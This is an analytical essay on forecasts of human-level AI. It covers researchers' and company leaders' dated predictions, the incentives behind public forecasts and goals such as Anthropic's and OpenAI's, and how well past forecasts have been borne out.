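Yann LeCun makes the best-known case that current methods lack something essential. Language models learn to predict the next word, and he accepts that this works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics. But he argues that this training does not teach them how the physical world behaves, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). A person can predict what an action will cause and plan accordingly. LeCun thinks language models just produce an answer, and he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that the step-by-step reasoning they write out is a "very, very inefficient" workaround.

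AMI Labs is trying to build "world models", which learn from video and physical interaction. LeCun's method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a simplified description of what will happen next rather than every pixel. A system shown a ball rolling towards the edge of a table should predict that the ball will fall, without having to predict the exact pattern of light on the carpet.

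LeCun is more certain about which methods will fail than about dates. At Davos in January 2026 he said, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (Fortune, 2026). While still at Meta, he told an interviewer that AGI would "clearly" not arrive in the next five years, according to The Decoder. FutureSearch reports that he has indicated AMI may have no product for about five years. If he expects his own method to yield no product until about 2031, he presumably expects human-level AI later than that.

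Results from 2026 have tested this view without settling it. In November Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, working with Claude. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be a major achievement for a technology that LeCun considers a dead end. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds can learn in 20 hours. This is consistent with his earlier statements about mathematics, but it also means that no success in mathematics could prove him wrong.

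Critics answered that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, which is a fair objection to his example. They also said that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This partly supports him, since he thinks people learn to drive quickly because they already understand the physical world.

How much LeCun's argument affects a timeline depends on the definition of human-level AI. A lack of physical understanding would delay high-level machine intelligence, but a system could in principle meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without controlling a robot.

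There is little independent evidence for LeCun's alternative yet. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that supported JEPA's aim but showed that current models of this kind were still brittle. FutureSearch gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a serious benchmark by 2028. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he was surprised that the simple form of prediction used in language models worked so well for text, after he had spent at least ten years on prediction for video.

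### Sutskever, Karpathy and Chollet

Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who thinks AI now needs new ideas more than larger models, said in late 2025 that AGI was five to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045, according to *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines* (2025). At Davos a few weeks later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave five to ten years, or about 2031 to 2036, which is entirely within Sutskever's range. Hassabis runs one of the largest laboratories and Sutskever runs a company with about 50 employees. They may disagree about methods, but they do not clearly disagree about the date. Sutskever's range extends later, as one would expect from someone who thinks progress depends on new ideas.

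Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a small education company, expects a "decade of agents" from late 2025 to about 2035, rather than a single breakthrough year. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Karpathy pointed out that the best ones could complete only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. That figure is already a poor guide to what agents can do, given that Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure. But his forecast is compatible with rapid improvement over the next few years, because the last, least reliable parts of a job could still take until 2035.

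METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more serious problem for the view that AI progress has reached a plateau, because the acceleration it describes began shortly before Sutskever and Karpathy made these remarks. However, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research rather than to computing power, so the assessment does not show that larger training runs alone would have been enough. Sutskever could reply that Anthropic sped up by doing more research, as he had recommended.

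François Chollet, who studies how to measure machine intelligence, argues that a system is intelligent if it can learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, rather than perform well on tasks it has been heavily trained on. *2025 in AI predictions* includes only one date from him, in a remark suggesting that the AI investment bubble would burst in 2026. This is not a forecast of human-level AI, since investors could lose money on language models in the same year that a small team discovers something better.

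### Small teams that expect AI soon

Other leaders of small teams have given very early dates. In 2018, Ben Goertzel half-jokingly chose December 2026 and Marek Rosa reluctantly chose 2028. When DeepMind was still a small start-up, Shane Legg expected human-level AI in the 2020s. Many participants at the AGI-09 conference were similarly optimistic, and thought the field needed breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers more than it needed money.

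These researchers agreed with LeCun that the field needed new ideas, but they expected to find them soon. In terms of the simple model, they gave the breakthrough a much higher chance of happening each year than the professor did. A small budget may therefore lead a team to choose a different method without making its forecast consistently earlier or later. Müller and Bostrom's survey supports this, as it found no relevant correlation between favoured methods and predicted dates. So do the responses of those in the Cybernews poll who thought that AGI needed a breakthrough and was at most five years away.

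### Which comes first, the doubt or the small team?

LeCun doubted language models before he left Meta for a small company, so a lack of computing power does not explain his doubt. He spent 12 years at Meta, first as founding director of its AI research group and then as chief AI scientist, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2025, while still there, he said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, and he was already advising researchers not to work on them, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports. He left that November, as Meta was concentrating on more powerful language models under a new chief AI officer. He explained that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by current models and that his kind of research had to happen elsewhere.

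Sutskever's case is harder to interpret. He was chief scientist of OpenAI while it was scaling up its models, and his best-known statements that the age of scaling was ending came after he had founded a company that needed a distinctive pitch. He may have already doubted scaling when he left OpenAI, or developed those doubts later while working on something else.

Most academics have never had a frontier company's resources, so nobody can compare their views before and after losing them. But two thirds of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing clusters at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. If a lack of computing power had led them to think it hardly matters, they would have less reason to want more. They could still want it to test new ideas properly while doubting that scale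 alone is enough, as 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey did.

A sudden increase in resources would be a better test. One respondent mentioned an initiative that was about to give Swiss universities 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If Swiss researchers' forecasts for human-level AI became several years earlier after the chips arrived, while those of researchers in similar countries did not, that would suggest that a lack of computing power leads researchers to forecast later dates.

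The well-funded small laboratories already provide a rough version of this test. AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence can each afford far more computing power than almost any university department, yet their founders doubt that current methods are enough. Safe Superintelligence nevertheless plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Sutskever seems to be betting that his company will need scale but must find the right idea first.

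## Public forecasts and goals, and whether organisations act on them

When an organisation publishes a date for human-level AI, investors use it to decide what the organisation is worth, engineers to decide where to apply for jobs, and officials to decide how soon they need new rules. The date can then change what people expect of AI even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

The sociologist Harro van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, studied this process, using examples such as the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. His central claim is that people convert promises about a technology into requirements. The conversion usually goes through several stages:

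- Someone promises, often vaguely, that a technology will soon be possible.
- The promise attracts attention and money, and its backers set up a project.
- The project needs targets, so its members translate the promise into specific functions and deadlines.
- Anyone who misses a target now seems to be falling behind, while each success makes the next promise easier to believe.

People treat a promise about a technology as a reason to act, and few go back to check whether it came true. Pesch (2019) points out in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a technology fails, its promoters can blame too little money or too much legislation. Nobody then examines whether the promoters were credible in the first place.

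Suppose a company announces that it will reach human-level AI by 2030. It raises money for the chips it would need by then and hires people who find the date plausible. A rival that privately expects 2040 can't risk being unprepared, so it plans for 2030 too. Outsiders see two companies preparing for 2030 and may count two independent opinions, although only one company forecast that date. If the first company later comes to expect 2040, saying so will disappoint its investors and staff, so in the earlier model of incentives, the reward for an early date has grown since the company first gave one.

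Promising human-level AI by a certain date can also make it more likely to arrive by then, because the promise attracts money for research. A company whose date turns out to be right may therefore have understood the technology well or been good at persuading investors.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) responded with a list of recommendations and a definition of powerful AI, which would be able to:

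- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use every digital tool available to a person doing computer work
- work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks
- operate laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

Anthropic and Amodei gave the date with very different degrees of confidence:

| Source | Wording | What it commits them to |
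|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer | A possibility |
| Submission to the White House, 6 March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | A possibility |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Near certainty by January 2029 |
| Anthropic's web post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Probably more than a 50% chance by early 2027 |

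In its web post, Anthropic attributes the most confident version of the claim to Amodei's essay, which contains the most cautious one. Someone who read only the web post would think the company had made a firm forecast, but the essay reads as a description of one possibility among several.

In the submission, Anthropic also projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and suggested that the government aim for 50 extra gigawatts for the AI industry by then. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and much wider use of AI in federal agencies. A company might want all of this because it sincerely expected powerful AI within two years, or because it wanted plentiful electricity, weaker Chinese competitors and a large new customer. The requests are therefore poor evidence of whether Anthropic believed its forecast.

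### Greenblatt's test

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt tried to turn Anthropic's statement into a forecast that could clearly prove right or wrong. He knew of no other AI company with an official forecast for AGI, and he gave Anthropic some credit for making one. He noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view.

The definition left open which jobs powerful AI could take over. Greenblatt reasoned that it should at least be able to do all or nearly all AI research and development work. If AI obviously could not do this or any comparable work by the start of July 2027, Anthropic's forecast would be wrong. Because Anthropic had given no probability, he assumed it meant about 50%.

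A forecaster who gives something a 50% chance will be wrong half the time, so one miss would prove little. Greenblatt therefore also worked out what would have to happen along the way. He started from *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's group, in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. By his estimate, real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, with 27 months still to go. Anthropic's date left about 17 months, so events would have to take only

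17 / 27 ≈ 63%

as long as in the scenario. On that schedule, AI would have to be able to do all of a frontier company's engineering by about mid-November 2026.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete half the time. The long-run trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. To meet Anthropic's date, that length would have to double in less than a month, compared with about seven months on the long-run trend. He considered several ways in which progress might outrun the trend:

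- AI might speed up its own development. But even if it made engineers ten times as fast, Greenblatt thought overall progress might be only about 70% faster.
- Someone might make a major breakthrough. He thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend came roughly once a decade.
- AI might automate engineering sooner than expected. He thought that powerful AI could still be one to four years away at that point.

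A reader of his analysis checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for the chance that a run of successes continues. METR's trend had held for six years, so the chance that it would hold for two more was

(7 / 8) × (8 / 9) = 7 / 9 ≈ 78%

That leaves a 22% chance of a break. If half of all breaks are upwards, the chance of faster progress is 11%. Anthropic's date needed a very large break, so 6% is reasonable by this method. Another reader objected that the recent doubling time was closer to three and a half months. Even at that rate, AI would have reached only tasks that take about three days by December 2026.

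The 6% estimate is now a year old, and METR's assessment of Anthropic has since led Greenblatt to expect faster progress. His test is still useful because it sets a deadline and a minimum standard that people can accept even if they disagree about the odds.

### Where Anthropic stands now

Anthropic's recent statements are less specific about dates. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a timeline of how AI has changed the company's work. The last stage, in which AI builds and trains new models itself, is dated "20XX?". Clark, who co-wrote the essay with Marina Favaro, gives more precise forecasts under his own name. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported that he put the chance of this happening by 2027 at about 30%.

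If powerful AI must be able to do AI research without people, as Greenblatt assumed, then Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thought in May 2026 that it would probably not arrive by the date the company gave in 2025. Clark may have a less demanding standard, but that is hard to reconcile with the original definition, since a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in computer science should be able to do most AI research.

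Anthropic does not seem to have formally withdrawn the forecast. In 2025, another reader of Greenblatt's analysis called the forecast a slightly stale company line and expected Anthropic either to update it or to stop mentioning it. Van Lente's account would predict no formal withdrawal, because withdrawing the date would be embarrassing and saying nothing does little harm. An innocent explanation is also possible, since the period Anthropic named is not over yet.

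### OpenAI's goals

OpenAI published goals rather than a forecast. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI organised its work around these dates but might be quite wrong about them.

A goal reveals less about beliefs than a forecast does. A sales manager may set a target of 100 cars while expecting to sell 70, because a demanding target makes people work harder. Similarly, Pachocki could sincerely aim for March 2028 while thinking 2030 is more likely. But the goal shows what OpenAI is spending its money on, and people inside and outside the company may come to treat March 2028 as its forecast.

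OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it had met the first goal, the intern stage. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

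Needing help is compatible with the definition, because human interns need help too. However, a stricter judge could reasonably have required a system that usually finishes a day's work alone. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result, so outsiders learned more about the system's capabilities from the reported rate of intervention than from OpenAI's announcement of success.

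The second goal needs a better test. OpenAI could publish a set of research problems now, state how much human help it will allow, and ask an outside organisation to judge the results in March 2028. A loose definition would help a company that mainly wanted to announce success on time, but one that sincerely wanted to inform the public would lose little by setting these terms now.

### The AGI clause

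For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare that it had reached AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights covered only what OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's own board decided when the company had reached it.

The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's public definition is very different: systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet the profit test by doing a few jobs extremely cheaply, and one that met the public definition might still earn too little because of competition.

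The companies have changed the terms twice since then:

- In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived.
- In April 2026 they agreed that the revenue share would run until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI made, up to a fixed total. Microsoft's rights still ran until 2032 but were no longer exclusive.

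The second change may indicate what OpenAI expected. If the panel had confirmed AGI in March 2028, OpenAI's target for its automated researcher, the October terms would have ended the revenue share almost three years earlier than the April terms do. If AGI arrived only in 2040, OpenAI would have paid for about ten years longer under the October terms. On this change alone, the April terms are better for OpenAI only if the panel would not have confirmed AGI until after 2030.

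The deal does not show that OpenAI privately expects AGI after 2030. OpenAI also gained a limit on its total payments and more freedom to work with Microsoft's competitors, which may have been worth more to it than the clause. The companies might also have argued for years over whether a system counted as AGI, which would have made the clause less valuable even to someone sure that AGI would arrive in 2028. Only the negotiators know how much each side valued the clause.

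### Revenue and spending

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #195* that someone who fully believed in the shortest timelines would act differently from most people who talk about them. To use this to test whether a company believes its own forecasts, one has to know what a sincere believer would do that a self-interested company would not.

Revenue projections are disputed evidence of whether a company believes its own AI forecasts. In late 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic projected $70 billion of revenue in 2028. One reader of Greenblatt's analysis took this to mean that Anthropic no longer believed its forecast, since AGI should be worth much more than that. Others replied that nobody could account for such an upheaval in a financial projection, and that companies prefer targets they can beat.

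The projection soon looked timid. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. At that rate the company would earn

4 × $16.8 billion ≈ $67 billion

in a year, close to its 2028 figure two years early.

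The revenue figures count against the simplest self-interested explanation, that Anthropic exaggerates to attract investors, because a company doing that would probably have projected too much revenue. But they do little to support the 2027 date, because Anthropic could earn $67 billion a year by selling very good programming assistants that still need people to direct them.

Anthropic's spending exceeds its revenue. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must therefore expect to grow a great deal.

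These contracts would make sense if Anthropic sincerely expected powerful AI, because it would need chips to run a "country of geniuses". They would also make sense if it simply wanted to serve more customers than OpenAI. How much a fact should change one's mind depends on how likely it is under each reading:

new odds = old odds × P(fact if sincere) / P(fact if self-interested)

If a sincere company would sign such contracts with 90% probability and a self-interested one with 80%, someone who started with even odds should move to 1.125 to 1, or about a 53% chance that the company is sincere. Even $800 billion of spending can be weak evidence of sincerity if both kinds of company would spend it. Hiring, which almost all of Anthropic's staff expected to continue, can be weak evidence for the same reason.

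Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is weak evidence of an enormous gamble on AGI, because $72.4 billion of it was, according to Mint, a one-off accounting charge linked to financing agreements. Mowshowitz explains that the charge arose because the company's shares had become more valuable, and he reports that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

### What Anthropic told investors

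Anthropic had to file a prospectus, known as an S-1, before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in an essay or an interview.

Anthropic gave investors an unusually stark warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nearly a third of its 335-page IPO filing dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic may have included the warning because its founders have always held this view and had to disclose it, or because disclosing a danger makes the company harder to sue and makes its product sound powerful. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks, so the length of the section is weak evidence for either explanation.

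Anthropic has selectively emphasised its confidence or its uncertainty about AI progress, depending on the audience. In 2025 it told the White House, which it wanted to act quickly, that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029. In a later passage quoted by Mint, it warned investors, who might sue, that its ability "to forecast or measure the rate at which our capabilities are advancing" was limited and that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Both statements could be sincere, since a company can be confident that something will happen and still be unsure how fast it is approaching.

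Anthropic was more open about its ambitions. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI develops better AI, and the company warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company that privately thought this was decades away would be taking a serious legal risk by building its prospectus around it. The prospectus is therefore some of the best available evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe in the general direction of their forecasts, though it is much weaker evidence for any particular year.

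Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus greatly understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the pressure to look respectable to investors outweighed any temptation to advertise the product by frightening them.

Amodei's public standing also matters to investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company's prospectus lists his reputation as a risk. For a listed company, openly admitting that its chief executive's best-known forecast was wrong could therefore do direct harm.

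### Calls to slow down

In 2026 company leaders began to call for slower progress while preparing to raise more money. On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for going public (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which discusses slowing or pausing AI development. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public.

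Anthropic thought the world should have the option of pausing AI development, and expected to slow or temporarily stop its own if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. It argued that if one company stopped alone, another would take the lead.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

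Six weeks later, the prospectus confirmed the limits of this commitment. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone. Shortly afterwards, METR published its finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace.

Amodei may sincerely think that dangerous AI could be close and that he is trapped in a race no single company can stop. He may instead be acting in his company's interest, since a leading company would benefit if everyone else stopped, and it gains attention and goodwill by proposing a pause it will probably never have to carry out. Quartz wrote that *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an earlier essay on the risks of powerful AI, was also "a positioning statement". In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that Anthropic's June essay contained "some marketing, and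 a lot of very sincere beliefs".

A conditional promise doesn't separate the two readings well because it is cheap. Suppose a pause would cost a company $20 billion, and there is a 5% chance that all its rivals will agree to one. The expected cost of the promise is then

0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion

The company would bear the full $20 billion cost if it paused alone. A sincere company might still refuse to pause alone, for the reason Anthropic gives, so refusing does not prove bad faith either.

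Steps that require a company to give something up, whatever its rivals do, are better evidence that it means what it says. Outside evaluators with real access could discover that a company's public claims about its pace are wrong, so a company that was bluffing would have reason to keep them out. The amount of access therefore matters. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's arrangement only as "at least some form of embedded evaluators", while Amodei's second essay on pacing sets out five elements for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken alone.

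According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text before further training, and has proposed them as a measure of the industry's pace. If other companies published theirs, outsiders could check claims of acceleration without relying on an executive's description. The figures also help OpenAI by showing customers and investors how fast it is improving.

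Individual employees can provide clearer evidence than companies. For example, Mowshowitz reports that Jacob Coxon has pledged to donate his shares in Anthropic. The pledge removes one obvious financial motive for the warnings he gave when he resigned, but it doesn't show that he is right about how close superintelligence is. Very few of his former colleagues have faced the same choice in public.

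If any of these calls for a slowdown succeed, the original forecasts will be harder to judge. Anthropic could miss its date because it was wrong about the technology or because governments and companies deliberately slowed down, and its leaders would probably prefer the second explanation. Forecasters could avoid this problem by publishing two dates now, one assuming development continues unhindered and one allowing for a pause.

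## Whose forecasts have come closer so far

Past forecasts can help explain why company staff and academics disagree. If company leaders' dates keep turning out closer than the surveys' dates, that supports the idea that insiders know more. If the leaders keep predicting things too early by a similar margin, incentives or selection become more likely causes. If the surveys are consistently late, academics may lack information or have their own reasons for caution.

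Nobody can score the main forecasts yet because most of the predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future. Only smaller milestones, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, have known outcomes.

### How much one event can show

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 6%. These are the chances that Ryan Greenblatt attributed to Anthropic and gave himself, in late 2025, for powerful AI by early 2027. If the event does not happen, the second forecaster gave the actual outcome 94% and the first gave it 50%, so the evidence favours the second by

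0.94 / 0.50 ≈ 1.9 to 1

If the event does happen, the evidence favours the first by

0.50 / 0.06 ≈ 8 to 1

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and a second gives it 6%. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should be about 89% confident in the first if the event happens, and about 65% confident in the second if it doesn't. The second forecaster loses more credibility by being wrong because 6% is a much bolder forecast than 50%.

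A single miss therefore changes little. A reader who trusted the first forecaster ten times as much as the second beforehand should still trust them about five times as much afterwards. Five misses in a row on similar forecasts would favour the second forecaster by about 24 to 1, but only if the events were independent. Events in AI forecasts rarely are, because one industry-wide slowdown could cause all five misses.

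One event also can't show why a forecaster was right, since they might have had inside information or been lucky. A missed forecast in early 2027 would be very weak evidence about whether human-level AI is more likely in 2029 or in 2060.

### Researcher surveys

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. The combined forecast for writing simple Python code from a specification and some examples was 2025, but AI could probably already do this when the researchers answered in October 2023.

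Part of this error comes from the method. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any that AI had since mastered, and fitted curves that start at the date of the later survey. The combined forecast for a task that AI can already do is therefore always too late.

The respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune an open language model (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. AI could probably do this by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. In 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on five of the seven, where 1 is the level of human experts. The forecast was not much of a mistake, though, because at least a 50% chance by 2028 allows for AI succeeding as early as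 2025.

The largest apparent error is in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Levent Alpoge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Mathematicians may take years to formally validate the Navier–Stokes solution. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, to 76,000. If either result stands, the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

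Researchers' forecasts have not always been too late, however. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15. They also expected AI to take longer to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants than the 2016 respondents had. The later respondents had six or seven more years of evidence, so the 2016 group was probably too optimistic about some of these tasks and jobs. The surveys' forecasts look least accurate for code and mathematics, where language models have improved fastest.

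### Expert panels and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields predicted future events, including AI's results on three benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. Participants also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

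| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this exaggerates the evidence, because all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology.

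Participants' accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to their views on long-term risks, so someone who predicted benchmark scores well in 2022 is not necessarily a good guide to what AI will do by 2100.

One question that resolves in 2030 is closer to the main dispute. Participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the 2012–2013 survey, would say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

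The Institute's newer panel also expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they have. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

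The size of that error is uncertain because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Institute's article pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The new model therefore added only two problems to those that some AI could already solve, a smaller gain than the rise in the best individual score from one to five suggests.

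In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours.

A forecast with a distant deadline is much harder to fault. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A solution in 2026 would count as a success for that forecast, despite coming 14 years early. Todd, who is also on the panel, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". His forecast is more useful because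 it is more specific and therefore easier to prove wrong.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI soon did better on benchmarks in a survey run by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. It recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compares their median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
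|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Even this optimistic group underestimated revenue by almost half. Its FrontierMath forecasts were much closer than those of the Institute's panel. Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panel members' forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

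Within the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people with late dates predict benchmark scores well but think that high scores show little about how close human-level AI is, and accurate short-term forecasts cannot settle whether they are right.

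### Company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the 90% forecast a miss. Greenblatt also thought it had not come true, but called the situation somewhat complicated. By the autumn of 2025 AI probably wrote most of the code that engineers at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, committed, so his forecast was too early by much less there than across the industry. Staff nevertheless estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, so even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would have been a poor guide to how much work AI was doing.

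Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has made bolder claims. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a very similar forecast of his "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk had quietly pushed back the date. In the 28 months between the two statements, Musk's deadline moved 24 months later. The two targets are not identical, but one would expect a forecast to slip like this if the forecaster had a reason to keep the date close.

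Amodei's 2023 and 2025 forecasts are better read as two separate predictions than as one that slipped, though some people suspect him of the same habit. In 2023 he said that a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In early 2025 he said that a "country of geniuses" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. The later target is much harder because it requires original research, which holding a conversation does not. The first forecast looks roughly right, though Amodei set no test for it.

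Other forecasts from people in the industry were correct or too cautious. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, correctly predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, according to Todd. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Anthropic's revenue projection for 2028 looks much too cautious.

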